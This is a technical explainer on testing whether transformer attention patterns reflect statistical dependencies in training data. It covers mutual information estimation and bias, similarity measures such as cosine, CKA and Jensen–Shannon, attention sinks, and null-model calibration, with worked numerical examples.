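# Comparing Attention Patterns with Statistical Dependencies in Training Data

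## Attention matrices and dependency matrices

Researchers compare attention patterns with statistical dependencies to find out what a transformer has learned from its training data. A transformer is a neural network that processes a sequence of items, such as the words of a sentence or the amino acids of a protein, and uses attention to let each position in the sequence draw information from the others. For every input, attention produces a matrix of weights. The weights in row i sum to one and set how much position i draws from each position. Researchers compute a dependency matrix from the data alone, and its entry (i, j) measures how strongly variables i and j are statistically related. Comparing the two matrices tests whether attention from i to j reflects a dependence between i and j in the training data.

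There is reason to expect attention to follow statistical dependencies in the data, because reading informative positions improves predictions and a transformer can move information between positions only through attention. Its other layers handle each position separately. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani et al., 2017), which introduced the transformer, noted that many attention patterns in its translation models seemed related to sentence syntax, though this observation came from inspecting examples. However, two positions can be strongly dependent in the data and still have a small attention weight between them. Another position may carry the same information, so the model can read either one, or the information may arrive indirectly, through a third position in an earlier layer.

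### How attention computes its weights

A model first converts each token (a word, a piece of a word, an amino acid or whatever unit the sequence consists of) into a vector of numbers. Three learned linear maps turn that vector into a query, a key and a value. To find how much position i reads from position j, the model takes the dot product of the query at i with the key at j and divides it by √d, where d is the length of the two vectors. It then passes the whole row of scores through a softmax, which exponentiates each score and divides by the sum of the row, so that the weights are positive and sum to one. Position i receives the average of the values at all positions, taken with these weights. In matrix form:

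attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Dividing by √d keeps the scores in a moderate range. If the components of queries and keys are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance d, so without the division the softmax would put nearly all the weight on one position when d is large.

Suppose the tokens are "the cat sleeps" and the query and key vectors are four-dimensional. The query of "sleeps" is (1, 2, 0, 1), and the keys are (0, 0, 1, 0) for "the", (0, 2, 0, 0) for "cat" and (2, 0, 0, 0) for "sleeps". The dot products are 0, 4 and 2, and dividing by √4 gives 0, 2 and 1. The exponentials of these are 1, 7.39 and 2.72. Dividing each by their sum, 11.11, gives weights of 0.09, 0.67 and 0.24, so the position of "sleeps" attends mostly to "cat".

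Models that generate text from left to right add a causal mask. The later tokens are what such a model has to predict, so it must not read them, and it sets their scores to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes their weights zero. Give "cat" the query (1, 0, 2, 0). Its scaled scores are 1, 0 and 1, and without a mask its weights would be 0.42, 0.16 and 0.42. With the mask the third score drops out and the other two yield 0.73 and 0.27. "The" can read only itself. The whole matrix is then:

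| Query | the | cat | sleeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| the | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| cat | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0 |
| sleeps | 0.09 | 0.67 | 0.24 |

A transformer computes many attention matrices for one input. Each layer works on the output of the layer below and contains several heads that run in parallel. Each head has its own linear maps and therefore its own attention matrix. In the model of Vaswani and colleagues, the encoder (the half that reads the source sentence, without a causal mask) had six layers of eight heads, so it computed 48 attention matrices per sentence.

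### Measures of dependence

Two variables are independent if their joint probability p(x, y) equals the product p(x)p(y) for all values, and the usual measures of dependence all start from the ratio of these two quantities. Let A and B be two positions in a sequence written in the symbols 0 and 1, with these joint probabilities:

| | B = 0 | B = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A = 0 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| A = 1 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

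Each symbol has probability 0.5 at each position, so independence would put 0.25 in every cell. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) belongs to a single pair of values:

PMI(x, y) = log ( p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y)) )

For equal symbols it is ln(0.4/0.25) = 0.47, and for unequal symbols ln(0.1/0.25) = −0.92. Mutual information (MI) is the average of the PMI over all pairs of values, each weighted by how often it occurs:

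I(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) log ( p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y)) )

Here that is 0.8 × 0.47 − 0.2 × 0.92, or about 0.19 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. With base-2 logarithms, the same dependence is 0.28 bits. MI is the average reduction in uncertainty about one variable from knowing the other, and it is zero only when the two are independent.

PMI suits questions about particular words. *Word Association Norms, Mutual Information, and Lexicography* (Church and Hanks, 1990) applied it to 44 million words of newswire text, in which "set" occurred 13,046 times and "off" 20,693 times. By chance, "off" would follow "set" about six times. It did so 463 times within a window of five words, roughly 76 times as often as expected by chance, which gives a PMI of 6.2 bits.

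Some theoretical work replaces the logarithm with a squared difference. Nichani, Damian and Lee (2024), in *How Transformers Learn Causal Structure with Gradient Descent*, use the chi-squared mutual information:

I_χ²(X; Y) = Σ (p(x, y) − p(x) p(y))² / (p(x) p(y))

The table above gives 4 × 0.15²/0.25 = 0.36. When dependence is weak, this measure is about twice the ordinary MI in nats, so the two usually rank weakly dependent pairs in the same order.

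Conditional mutual information, finally, is the MI that remains between two variables once a third (or a whole set of others) is known. One computes the MI separately for each value z of the third variable and averages:

I(X; Y | Z) = Σ p(z) Σ p(x, y | z) log ( p(x, y | z) / (p(x | z) p(y | z)) )

### Direct and indirect dependence

The example extends to a chain A → B → C, in which B copies A and C copies B, each with a 20% error rate. A and C agree when both copies are right or both are wrong, which has probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, so their mutual information is 0.066 nats. But only B connects A and C, so they are independent given B, and I(A; C | B) is zero. A and B keep 0.126 of their 0.193 nats after conditioning on C. The dependence between A and B is direct because it remains after conditioning on all other variables, while the dependence between A and C is indirect.

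Plain MI does not reliably distinguish direct from indirect dependencies. The data processing inequality guarantees that the two ends of a chain never share more information than neighbors along it, but this does not hold across different chains. If each link has a 5% copying error rate, the ends of a three-variable chain share 0.38 nats, twice as much as two directly linked variables elsewhere in the data with a 20% error rate. Ranking all pairs by MI would then put the indirect pair above the direct one.

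Protein researchers met this problem early, because positions that touch in the folded molecule tend to change together in evolution. Marks, Colwell and colleagues (2011), in *Protein 3D Structure Computed from Evolutionary Sequence Variation*, found that contacts predicted from high MI were often wrong, and they suspected chains of this kind. They argued that any measure computed on one pair at a time has the same weakness, so they used a model of the whole sequence that accounts for all pair frequencies jointly. However, indirect covariation can also reflect a real physical constraint. According to *Multidimensional mutual information methods for the analysis of covariation*, distant positions constrain one another because small shifts along a row of touching residues can compensate for a change of volume at one end.

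In text, the connecting variable is often hidden. Zhang and Hashimoto (2021) point out in *On the Inductive Bias of Masked Language Modeling* that all the words of an article depend on its topic, so almost any two of them have some mutual information. Conditioning on the remaining words removes most of it if those words reveal the topic. To compare the two measures, Zhang and Hashimoto joined the words of short sentences into trees along the strongest dependencies and checked the links against grammatical annotation. Trees from PMI matched 33.94% of the annotated links, little better than the 28.50% of random trees. Trees from conditional MI matched 58.74%, and linking adjacent words matched 54.13%. They had to take the conditional values from the predictions of BERT, a language model that fills in masked words, so the result describes the dependencies BERT has learned and is not an independent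 measurement of the text.

Conditioning can also create dependence. Let A and C be independent fair coin flips, and let B record whether they match. I(A; C) is zero, but given B, each flip determines the other, so I(A; C | B) is 0.69 nats. A matrix of conditional MI will therefore link two causes of a common effect even when neither influences the other.

### Estimation from counts

Nobody knows the true probabilities, so in practice one counts how often each pair of values occurs and puts the observed frequencies into the formula. The result is too high on average. Even for independent variables the observed table never factorizes exactly, and since MI cannot be negative, every chance deviation pushes the estimate up. For variables with a and b values and N independent samples, the bias is approximately

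(a − 1)(b − 1) / (2N) nats.

*Bias-Corrected Estimators for Joint Entropy, Conditional Entropy, and Mutual Information* (Bâ, 2026) derives the formula and applies it to a table of three driver age groups by four classes of insurance claim. The true mutual information is 0.0097 nats. With 100 drivers, the bias is 0.03 nats, about three times the true value.

Proteins have 20 amino acids, so two independent columns in 1,000 aligned sequences will show about 19 × 19 / 2,000 = 0.18 nats of MI, nearly as much as the direct link between A and B in the example. The standard deviation under independence is only 0.013 nats, by the formula √(D/2)/N with D = (a − 1)(b − 1) in *Ranking by Dependence* (Steck, 2012). This bias distorts the ranking of pairs because it differs between columns, whereas an offset common to all pairs would leave the ranking intact. Two columns in which only five amino acids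 occur have a bias of 0.008 nats, so a real dependence of 0.1 nats between them ranks below two unrelated columns with all 20 amino acids. *Validation of Coevolving Residue Algorithms via Pipeline Sensitivity Analysis* draws the same conclusion from earlier work on alignments, where high MI tends to come from columns with more distinct amino acids.

Subtracting the bias helps as long as the data fill the table. *Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* (2026) compares several corrections on tables of varying sparsity. In the well-filled tables, the simple subtraction averaged 0.11 bits, less than the variation between random seeds. In the sparser groups, it averaged −1.15 and −2.46 bits, which are impossible values for mutual information. The more elaborate corrections also failed there, but less obviously. The amino acid table has 400 cells for 1,000 sequences, and many combinations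 will be missing, so 0.18 is a rough figure. Steck recommends using a smaller, effective D when some combinations never occur.

The formula also assumes independent samples, but related proteins inherit the same amino acids from a common ancestor, so a thousand related sequences carry less information than a thousand independent ones. *Disentangling Direct from Indirect Co-Evolution of Residues in Protein Alignments* notes that this shared ancestry alone produces dependence between positions that have no functional connection.

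Estimating conditional MI takes far more data. The samples have to be split by the value of the conditioning variable, and *Separation-Utility Pareto Frontier* (2026) shows that each subset adds a bias calculated from its own smaller sample size. The weighted sum of these biases is the original bias times the number of subsets. For a single conditioning column with 20 amino acids, that would be 3.6 nats, more than the maximum of 3.0 nats that two such columns can share. At that point, neither the bias approximation nor the estimate is reliable. Work on direct dependence therefore mostly fits a model of all variables instead of counting.

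### Why the two matrices cannot match entry for entry

The mutual information between i and j is the same as that between j and i. Attention has no such symmetry, and each of its rows must sum to one. For the chain A → B → C the MI matrix, in nats, is:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.69 | 0.19 | 0.07 |
| B | 0.19 | 0.69 | 0.19 |
| C | 0.07 | 0.19 | 0.69 |

If the diagonal is dropped and each row is rescaled to sum to one, as in attention, row A becomes 0.74 for B and 0.26 for C, while row B becomes 0.50 for each neighbor. The entry from A to B now differs from the entry from B to A, although both reflect the same dependence. A row-normalized matrix shows how a variable's dependence is divided among its partners, but not the total. A variable that depends on nothing has a row of zeros in the MI matrix, apart from its own entropy on the diagonal, but its attention weights must still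 sum to one. In the construction of Nichani and colleagues, if no earlier position influences position i, it puts a weight of 1/i on each position up to and including itself.

A causally masked attention matrix can exactly match a symmetric dependency matrix only in the useless case where each position attends only to itself. The mask sets every entry above the diagonal to zero, and symmetry then requires every entry below the diagonal to be zero too.

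### The steps of a comparison

Every comparison therefore requires several choices about how to make the two matrices comparable, and studies that choose differently can reach different results on the same model.

The comparison requires choosing heads and layers. Averaging over all heads can hide a single informative one, while reporting the best of 48 risks selecting a chance match. A single head also may not capture the whole structure. When Nichani and colleagues generated sequences in which each position depended on several earlier ones, each trained head picked out a different one of these "parents", so only the heads together matched the true graph. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Provably Learn Directed Acyclic Graphs via Kernel-Guided Mutual Information*, warn that heads may also collapse onto the same parent and neglect the rest, and they design a training objective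 to prevent this. The choice of layer matters because a position's vector holds little besides its own token in the first layer but includes information from other positions in later layers, where a weight on position j no longer means a weight on token j alone.

Attention varies from input to input, whereas a dependency matrix describes the whole dataset, so most comparisons average attention over many inputs. This is straightforward for aligned proteins, because position 40 is the same site in every sequence. The seventh word of one sentence doesn't correspond to the seventh word of another, so for text one can instead let rows and columns stand for word types, average the attention between all occurrences of two words, and compare the result with their PMI. Mutual information is not always computed from the data. *Unsupervised Semantic Segmentation Facilitates Model Understanding* (2026)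 computes it from the attention map, to measure how much the attended position depends on the query position, and averages it over images and heads.

The simplest way to symmetrize a matrix is to average it with its transpose, which discards order. Church and Hanks chose not to do this with their word counts because order was informative. "Bread" came before "butter" 15 times and after it once. Averaging an attention matrix this way makes the comparison with MI fairer but rules out any claim about direction. Nichani and colleagues normalize rows, while Cheng and colleagues normalize columns, so anyone who overlooks the difference will compare one matrix with the transpose of the other.

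The diagonal of an MI matrix holds each variable's entropy, which is usually the largest number in its row. It has no counterpart in attention, so it is usually best to leave it out of the comparison. Under a causal mask, only the entries below the diagonal are informative. The first rows tell us little because a position that can attend to only one or two positions gives them large weights regardless of the data. Some special tokens represent no part of the input. Deleting their columns after the softmax leaves rows that sum to less than one, so the rows must either be rescaled or be compared with unequal totals.

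The dependency statistic should be chosen as carefully as the attention measure, since MI, PMI and conditional MI can rank the same pairs differently. Protein studies commonly adjust MI with the average product correction, which *Mutual information and variants for protein domain-domain contact prediction* describes. It multiplies the average MI of column i by that of column j, divides by the overall average, and subtracts the result from the MI of the pair. If two columns average 0.3 and 0.2 nats with all others and the overall average is 0.2, the expected background is 0.3, and a raw value of 0.35 falls to 0.05. The correction removes much of the MI that shared ancestry and large alphabets add across a whole column, but it does not separate direct from indirect dependencies.

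The last step is to compare the two matrices. Some comparisons are only visual. *Long-Sequence Recommendation Models Need Decoupled Embeddings* (2024) shows MI computed from a recommender's training data beside the learned attention and judges which model's attention is closer to the MI. Others compute a single similarity score, such as cosine similarity, Pearson correlation or centered kernel alignment (CKA), and compare it with the score from a null model, a baseline with the structure of interest removed.

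## Similarity scores and how to read high and moderate values

A similarity score reduces two matrices to a single number, so some differences between them do not affect it. The score for two unrelated matrices also varies by measure, so a value of 0.75 can be strong evidence of similarity on one measure and no evidence on another.

### Cosine similarity and correlation

Cosine similarity treats each matrix as one long list of entries. For an attention matrix A and a dependency matrix D it is

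cos(A, D) = Σ Aᵢⱼ Dᵢⱼ / √(Σ Aᵢⱼ² · Σ Dᵢⱼ²)

where each sum runs over all pairs (i, j) in the comparison. In general it ranges from −1 to 1, but attention weights and MI are never negative, which leaves 0 to 1. It reaches 1 only if one matrix is a multiple of the other.

Unrelated matrices get high cosine similarity scores when they have no negative entries. If every entry of both matrices is an independent random number, uniform between 0 and 1, the product of two entries averages 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4 and the square of one averages 1/3. The cosine for large matrices is then close to (1/4)/(1/3) = 0.75. This baseline is lower when the entries are more uneven. For example, it is 0.5 for an exponential distribution, which has many small values and a few large ones.

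Pearson correlation removes this baseline by subtracting each matrix's mean before taking the cosine:

r = Σ (Aᵢⱼ − Ā)(Dᵢⱼ − D̄) / √(Σ (Aᵢⱼ − Ā)² · Σ (Dᵢⱼ − D̄)²)

The Pearson correlation ranges from −1 to 1 and is close to 0 for the two random matrices. It measures only how well a straight line relates the entries, so it can understate agreement here because the softmax exponentiates its scores. Suppose one position has dependencies of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 with four others and gives them attention weights of 0.01, 0.02, 0.07 and 0.90. The dependencies and weights rank the four positions in the same order, but their Pearson correlation is 0.81.

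Spearman's rank correlation applies Pearson's formula to the ranks of the entries instead of their values, so it gives 1 in this example. However, it counts a swap between two negligible weights as much as a swap between the two largest. Most entries of a typical attention matrix are close to zero, and their order may be mostly noise.

### Jensen–Shannon divergence

Each row of an attention matrix is a probability distribution, so one can also compare the matrices row by row with a measure made for distributions. The Jensen–Shannon divergence between rows p and q is

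JS(p, q) = ½ Σ pⱼ ln(pⱼ/mⱼ) + ½ Σ qⱼ ln(qⱼ/mⱼ), with m = (p + q)/2.

Jensen-Shannon divergence is 0 for identical rows and ln 2 = 0.69 nats for rows with no positions where both have weight, so low values mean similarity. Computing it requires rescaling each row of the dependency matrix to sum to one, which makes a row of pure estimation noise count as much as a row of strong dependencies. The measure also ignores the distance between positions, so a head that puts all its weight one word to the left of the correct word gets the same 0.69 as a head that puts it at the far end of the text.

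### Centered kernel alignment

Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed CKA for comparing the activations of two neural networks. Let X be a table with a row for each example and a column for each neuron of one network, and Y the same for the other. The products K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ contain the dot product of every pair of examples. CKA is

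CKA(K, L) = tr(KHLH) / √(tr(KHKH) · tr(LHLH))

where multiplying by H on both sides subtracts the row and column means. This is the cosine of the two centered matrices. *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) gives its range as 0 to 1 and notes that rescaling or rotating the activations leaves it unchanged.

Reordering the neurons is a special case of such a rotation. Kornblith and colleagues wanted CKA to be insensitive to it because the order of neurons is arbitrary and differs between two networks that compute the same thing.

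For attention this property is a problem. If the attention matrix A takes the place of X, its columns are the keys, that is, the tokens from which the model reads. Let P be a matrix that reorders them. Then

(AP)(AP)ᵀ = A P Pᵀ Aᵀ = AAᵀ

and the score cannot change. It depends on which queries have similar rows and not on where those rows point. Suppose that in the data position 1 depends on position 2, and position 3 on position 4, while a head links 1 with 3 and 2 with 4:

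| Query | Partner in the data | Partner in the attention matrix |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 1 | 4 |
| 3 | 4 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 |

When all weight is on the partner, AAᵀ and DDᵀ both equal the identity matrix, so CKA is 1 even though every query attends to the wrong token and the cosine similarity of A and D is 0.

CKA computed this way also has a high baseline. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that CKA's expected value for unrelated data grows with the ratio of columns to rows. An attention matrix over a whole sequence is square, and CKA between two large square matrices of independent random entries is about 0.5.

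One can also use the two matrices directly as K and L. *SOTAlign* (Roschmann, Krzakala et al., 2026) does this with tables of similarities between images and texts. The result is a centered cosine, which is like a Pearson correlation but subtracts row and column means instead of one overall mean. It does change when the keys are reordered, and in the four-position example it is −0.33. A study that reports "CKA between attention and MI" must therefore state which matrices it used as K and L.

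### Scores for detecting links

When the reference is a list of true links, such as the pairs of amino acids that touch in a folded protein, one can rank all pairs by attention and measure how well the ranking separates links from non-links. Precision among the top k is the fraction of the k highest-ranked pairs that are true links. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen true link ranks above a randomly chosen non-link, with ties counting half. Both range from 0 to 1, but their chance levels differ. A random ranking gives, on average, a precision equal to the proportion of true links among all pairs, and an AUROC of 0.5 whatever that proportion is.

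When links are rare, AUROC and precision can give very different impressions. A sequence of 100 positions has 4,950 pairs. Suppose 50 of them are true links, spread evenly over the top tenth of the attention ranking. The AUROC is 0.95, close to the maximum of 1, but only about 5 of the top 50 pairs are true links. That precision of 10% is still ten times the chance level of 1%. Both scores use only the order of the pairs, so neither tests whether stronger dependencies get more attention.

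### Attention sinks

In many trained transformers, most of the attention goes to a single token, called an attention sink, regardless of the content. A common explanation is that softmax weights must sum to one, so a head with no relevant token to attend to must still put its weight somewhere. According to *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026), sinks in language models often occur at early positions or special tokens, while in image transformers they include particular image patches. Some newer designs reduce this concentration by adding a gate that can suppress a head's output.

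Papamichalis and Ruane (2026), in *Which Question Is Your Attention Metric Answering?*, show how sinks distort similarity scores. Their smallest example has three heads, p, q and r. Each column of the table gives one head's attention weights for a sink and two content tokens:

| Token | Head p | Head q | Head r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sink | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| a | 0.08 | 0.24 | 0.02 |
| b | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.08 |

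Heads p and q both prefer a to b by four to one, while r has the opposite preference. But p and r put the same weight on the sink. Which head is closer to p depends on whether the analyst keeps the sink column or drops it and rescales the rest to sum to one:

| Measure | p–q, sink kept | p–r, sink kept | p–q, sink dropped | p–r, sink dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | 0.9693 | 0.9956 | 1 | 0.4706 |
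| Jensen–Shannon divergence | 0.0324 | 0.0193 | 0 | 0.1927 |
| Euclidean distance | 0.2592 | 0.0849 | 0 | 0.8485 |
| Aitchison distance | 1.1022 | 1.9605 | 0 | 1.9605 |

With the sink, the first three measures all make r the closer head. Without it, they all make q the closer one.

The Aitchison distance, which comes from the statistics of proportions, gives the same answer both times. It takes the logarithm of every weight, subtracts the row's average logarithm, and measures the ordinary Euclidean distance between the results. What it compares are therefore ratios of weights, and the ratio of a to b is the same with or without the sink. Its square splits exactly into two parts:

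d(p, q)² = d_content(p, q)² + (b(p) − b(q))²

The content part is the Aitchison distance between the rows after dropping the sink. The other part compares the sink balance b, which for a row of n tokens is

b = √((n − 1)/n) · ln(sink weight / geometric mean of the other weights).

For p this gives 0.816 × ln(0.90/0.04) = 2.54 and for q 0.816 × ln(0.70/0.12) = 1.44. Since p and q have identical content, the distance between them is the difference between these values, 1.10. The distance of 1.96 between p and r comes entirely from their difference in content.

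Papamichalis and Ruane then examined ten pretrained models, nine for language and one for images. They drew 50,000 triples of heads from each model and asked which of two heads was closer to the third. Dropping the sink reversed between 17% and 47% of the answers, depending on the model and the measure. A rate of 50% would mean that the answers with and without the sink were unrelated. The image model, which puts little weight on its sink, had the lowest rates (17–23%). Llama-3.2-1B, which puts 84% of its attention on the first token, had the highest (44–47%).

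Strong sinks also leave the usual scores very little room to vary. If two rows both have a sink weight of at least s, with s above one half, their cosine similarity must exceed

1 − (1 − s)² / (s² + (1 − s)²).

This is 0.94 at s = 0.8 and 0.988 at s = 0.9. All pairs of heads then look nearly identical, and differences in content change only the second or third decimal place.

Dropping the sink is not always the right choice. Papamichalis and Ruane removed the 20% of heads that most resembled another head, choosing them either by Jensen–Shannon divergence with the sink included or by the content distance. In Llama-3.2-1B, perplexity (a measure of prediction error) rose from 15 to 2,094 with the sink included, but only to 64 with the content distance. In Pythia-1.4B, it rose from 20 to 33 with the sink included and to 378 with the content distance. The weight a head puts on the sink can therefore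 be informative about its function.

#### What carries over to comparisons with data

This study compares heads with heads, which look too similar when they share a sink. A dependency matrix normally has no sink, so a head that has one looks too different from it. For example, take a dependency row of (0, 0.8, 0.2) for the sink and the two content tokens. Head p divides its content attention in exactly this proportion, but its cosine similarity with the row is 0.09. Dropping the sink raises the similarity to 1.

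The narrow band is now at the bottom of the scale, because a head with 80% of its attention on the sink cannot have a cosine above 0.24 with a row that has a zero there, however well the other weights agree. Rankings can still reverse. A head with weights (0.20, 0.16, 0.64) puts four times as much weight on the wrong token as on the right one, but its sink weight is small, so its cosine with the dependency row is 0.45, five times that of head p. The 17–47% figure counts triples of heads, so it is not an estimate of how often a comparison with data would change.

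In *Attention Sinks in Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation*, Mutisya and Mugane (2026) studied NLLB-200, a translation model from Meta. They found that 83–91% of the attention from the translation to the source sentence went to tokens without content, mostly the end-of-sentence marker. They also computed the cosine similarity between the average attention and a uniform distribution, which has no sinks. It rose from 36.7% on the raw weights to 70.7% after they dropped the sinks and rescaled the rest. Sinks lower the similarity to a sink-free statistic of the training data in the same way.

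The separation into sink and content also applies here, so one can report the sink's share separately and compare only the content with the data. The Aitchison distance is less convenient here than between heads because it needs the logarithm of every entry, and a dependency matrix may contain zeros. One can replace the zeros with a small number, but the distance then depends on the number chosen. Cosine similarity or Jensen–Shannon divergence on the rescaled content rows avoids this problem. Papamichalis and Ruane found that Jensen–Shannon divergence on these rows ranks pairs of heads almost as the Aitchison content distance does, with rank correlations of about 0.96 or more, so dropping the sink matters more than the choice of distance.

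With the centered cosine, the size of the sink's share also has no effect on the score if every query gives the sink the same share. Attention rows all have the same mean, so centering only subtracts the column means, which turns the sink's column into zeros. If the share varies between queries, that variation remains.

Dropping a column is safe when the sink is a special token. If the sink is the first word of the text, its column may also contain real dependencies, and dropping it removes those from the comparison too.

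### High scores without agreement on pairs

A high score can come from a coarse pattern that both matrices share but that has little to do with which particular pairs depend on each other. The most common such pattern is a decline with distance. Nearby words, amino acids and events tend to depend on each other more than distant ones, and many heads attend mostly to nearby positions. Suppose distance accounts for 80% of the variance of the attention weights and 60% of the variance of the MI values, and both decline with distance in the same way. The Pearson correlation will be √(0.8 × 0.6) = 0.69 even if everything else in the two matrices is unrelated.

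Genome researchers have a standard remedy for this. Hi-C maps record how often pairs of positions on a chromosome touch, and since neighbors always touch more often, any two maps correlate. *Measuring the reproducibility and quality of Hi-C data* describes HiCRep, a method that groups the pairs by their distance along the chromosome, computes a correlation within each group, and takes a weighted average of the correlations. *Unveiling chromatin dynamics with virtual epigenome* reports the correlation separately for each distance. Both methods work for attention and MI without modification, since each distance is one diagonal of the matrix.

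Word frequency also inflates correlations based on raw counts, because common words have large totals in both tables. More generally, some columns may have high values throughout, for example because a variable with more possible values can share more information with every other variable. If attention also favors those columns, the matrices will correlate even without agreeing on any specific pair. Subtracting row and column means removes the part of this effect that is the same for a whole row or column.

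Shared zeros can also produce a high score. Setting everything above the diagonal to zero in both of the earlier random matrices, as a causal mask does, raises the Pearson correlation over the whole matrix from 0 to 0.6. The entries below the diagonal are still unrelated, but both matrices are now low in the same half. If the analyst counts the masked pairs as non-links and true links are rare, the AUROC of random attention also rises, from 0.5 to about 0.75. Both problems can be solved by leaving out the masked pairs, which the model could not have attended to.

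### Moderate scores despite agreement

Noise limits how high a correlation can be. The reliability of a matrix is the share of the variance between its entries that does not come from estimation error. If the errors in the two matrices are independent, then

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of A × reliability of D).

With reliabilities of 0.9 for attention and 0.6 for MI, the factor is √0.54, or about 0.73. This is the noise ceiling, the highest correlation to expect even if the true matrices match perfectly. An observed correlation of 0.55 therefore corresponds to a true correlation of about 0.75.

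To estimate reliability, one can split the data in half, compute the matrix on each half and correlate the two matrices. Because each matrix uses only half the data, their correlation h understates the reliability of the full matrix, which is 2h/(1 + h). For example, if the two halves give MI matrices that correlate at 0.43, the reliability of the full matrix is 0.60. This method misses errors that repeat in both halves, such as the upward bias of MI for variables with many values, so the true ceiling may be lower than the estimate.

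A score can also be moderate because the structure is split across several heads. If a position depends equally on two earlier ones, its dependency row is (0.5, 0.5). A head that attends to only one of them has the row (1, 0) and a cosine similarity of 0.71, so individual heads can have moderate scores even when the model has learned the structure perfectly. Averaging that head with one that attends to the other position gives a perfect match. Averaging does not help if both heads attend to the same position, as happened in an experiment by Cheng and colleagues.

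Finally, the reference statistic may be the wrong one. Let a and b be random digits and s the last digit of their sum. The MI between a and s is zero, because s is equally likely to be any digit whatever a is, yet a model has to read both a and b to predict s. Given b, the MI between a and s is ln 10 ≈ 2.3 nats, the highest possible value. *Shattered Compositionality* (2026) reports the same problem for transformers that learn to add four numbers. In its training data, most of the MI between single input digits and single output digits vanishes, except for the highest digits. Conditioning on the carry into the next higher place reveals the dependence in the lower digits. A comparison of a working addition model's attention with plain MI would therefore show little agreement, because the MI matrix misses dependencies that the model needs.

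### Null models

The simplest null model shuffles labels. One randomly reassigns the positions of the dependency matrix, reordering rows and columns together so that it remains a possible dependency matrix, and computes the score again. After K shuffles, the p-value is

p = (1 + number of shuffled scores at least as high as the real one) / (K + 1).

*Towards Test-Time Adaptation for Emergent Language under Complexity Shifts* (2026) applies this formula to CKA scores with 1,000 shuffles, so its lowest possible p-value is about 0.001. A weak relationship can still have a low p-value. A sequence of 200 positions has 19,900 pairs, and with that many, a correlation of 0.03 may exceed every shuffled score.

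Gröger and colleagues also use the shuffles to rescale the score. They take a threshold τ that only 5% of shuffled scores exceed and compute (score − τ)/(1 − τ), setting negative results to zero. For example, a cosine of 0.82 with a threshold of 0.77 gives a calibrated score of 0.22.

#### Calibrating the best head

Any selection the analyst made must be repeated on the shuffled data. If unrelated heads score 0 on average with a standard deviation of 0.05, the best of 48 independent heads will still score about 0.11. Gröger and colleagues handle the equivalent problem for layers by applying each shuffle to all layers and recording the highest score. They used this method on 204 pairs of vision and language models. Earlier work had found that similarity in these pairs increased with the models' ability. For CKA, the correlation between similarity and language ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45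 after calibration. For a measure of whether the two models agree on each item's nearest neighbors, the correlation stayed near 0.85.

*From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) objects that this calibration can itself reverse a trend. Using attention heads as an example, suppose one model's best head scores 0.60 with a baseline of 0.10, but the model also has a diffuse head with a baseline of 0.50. The shuffled maximum will be near 0.50, so the calibrated score is (0.60 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50) = 0.20. In another model, the best head scores 0.55 and all baselines are 0.20, which gives 0.44. The second model now ranks first despite its lower raw score, because the first model's diffuse head lowered its calibrated score even though that head was not selected. It is therefore better to subtract each head's own baseline before choosing the best head, and to repeat the whole procedure, including the choice,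 in every shuffle. The repetition is needed because Gröger and colleagues found that calibrating each score separately and then taking the maximum still inflates the result.

#### Keeping distance and architecture in the null

Shuffling labels destroys all structure, including the decline in values with distance, so a score that beats this null model may show only that both matrices favor neighbors. A distance-matched null model compares each linked pair with unlinked pairs the same distance apart, or shuffles values only within each diagonal. Gröger and colleagues argue more generally that data with groups or clusters need restricted shuffles that preserve this structure.

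Another option is to shuffle the input instead of the matrix. *StructLens* (Sakajo, Hudi and colleagues, 2026) gave language models text with the tokens in random order, leaving only the start marker in place. It examined which tokens had similar internal vectors and found fewer links within short stretches of text after shuffling. The same test applies to attention. If a head attends to the previous token just as strongly in scrambled text, it is responding to position and not content.

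Scoring an untrained model with the same architecture but random weights shows how much of the trained model's score comes from the architecture. The untrained model has the same causal mask and position encoding, and identical tokens already have similar keys in its first layer. Only the amount by which the trained model scores higher can be due to training.

Uniform attention, where each position spreads its weight evenly over every position it can read, is a stricter baseline than random attention. Without a mask, its cosine similarity with a dependency matrix of random entries between 0 and 1 is 0.87, compared with 0.75 for random attention. A trained head that scores 0.85 against such a matrix would therefore do worse than uniform attention. When the reference is a list of links, another useful baseline is to predict the links from properties of the individual variables, such as the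 average activity of each gene, without any information about pairs.

### Why there is no universal threshold

The score that unrelated matrices receive depends on the measure, the mask, the attention sink and how uneven the entries are, and the highest attainable score depends on noise and on how the model distributes computation across heads. Gröger and colleagues note that representational similarity has no ground-truth scale, and the same is true of agreement between attention and data.

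Models that learn the same thing from the same data can still have low similarity scores. In *Unraveling Syntax*, Schulz, Mitropolsky and Poggio (2026) trained small transformers on an artificial grammar resembling Python, 30 times from different random starting weights, and compared the activations of all 435 pairs of runs. The average CKA was only about 0.25 to 0.35 in the attention layers and about 0.5 in the layers that process each position separately. Under a rule that calls scores below 0.5 weak, a model's attention layers would be only weakly similar to those of its retrained copies. These scores compare activations, not attention matrices, but one can measure the agreement between the attention matrices of two training runs in the same way and use it as a reference point.

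A similarity score can be interpreted only alongside its baseline and noise ceiling. A Pearson correlation of 0.45 between attention and mutual information is little evidence of a relationship beyond the effect of distance if distance alone yields 0.43 and the ceiling is 0.9. If the distance-matched baseline is 0 and the ceiling is 0.5, the same 0.45 is close to the highest score the data allow.

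## Sequences generated from a known graph

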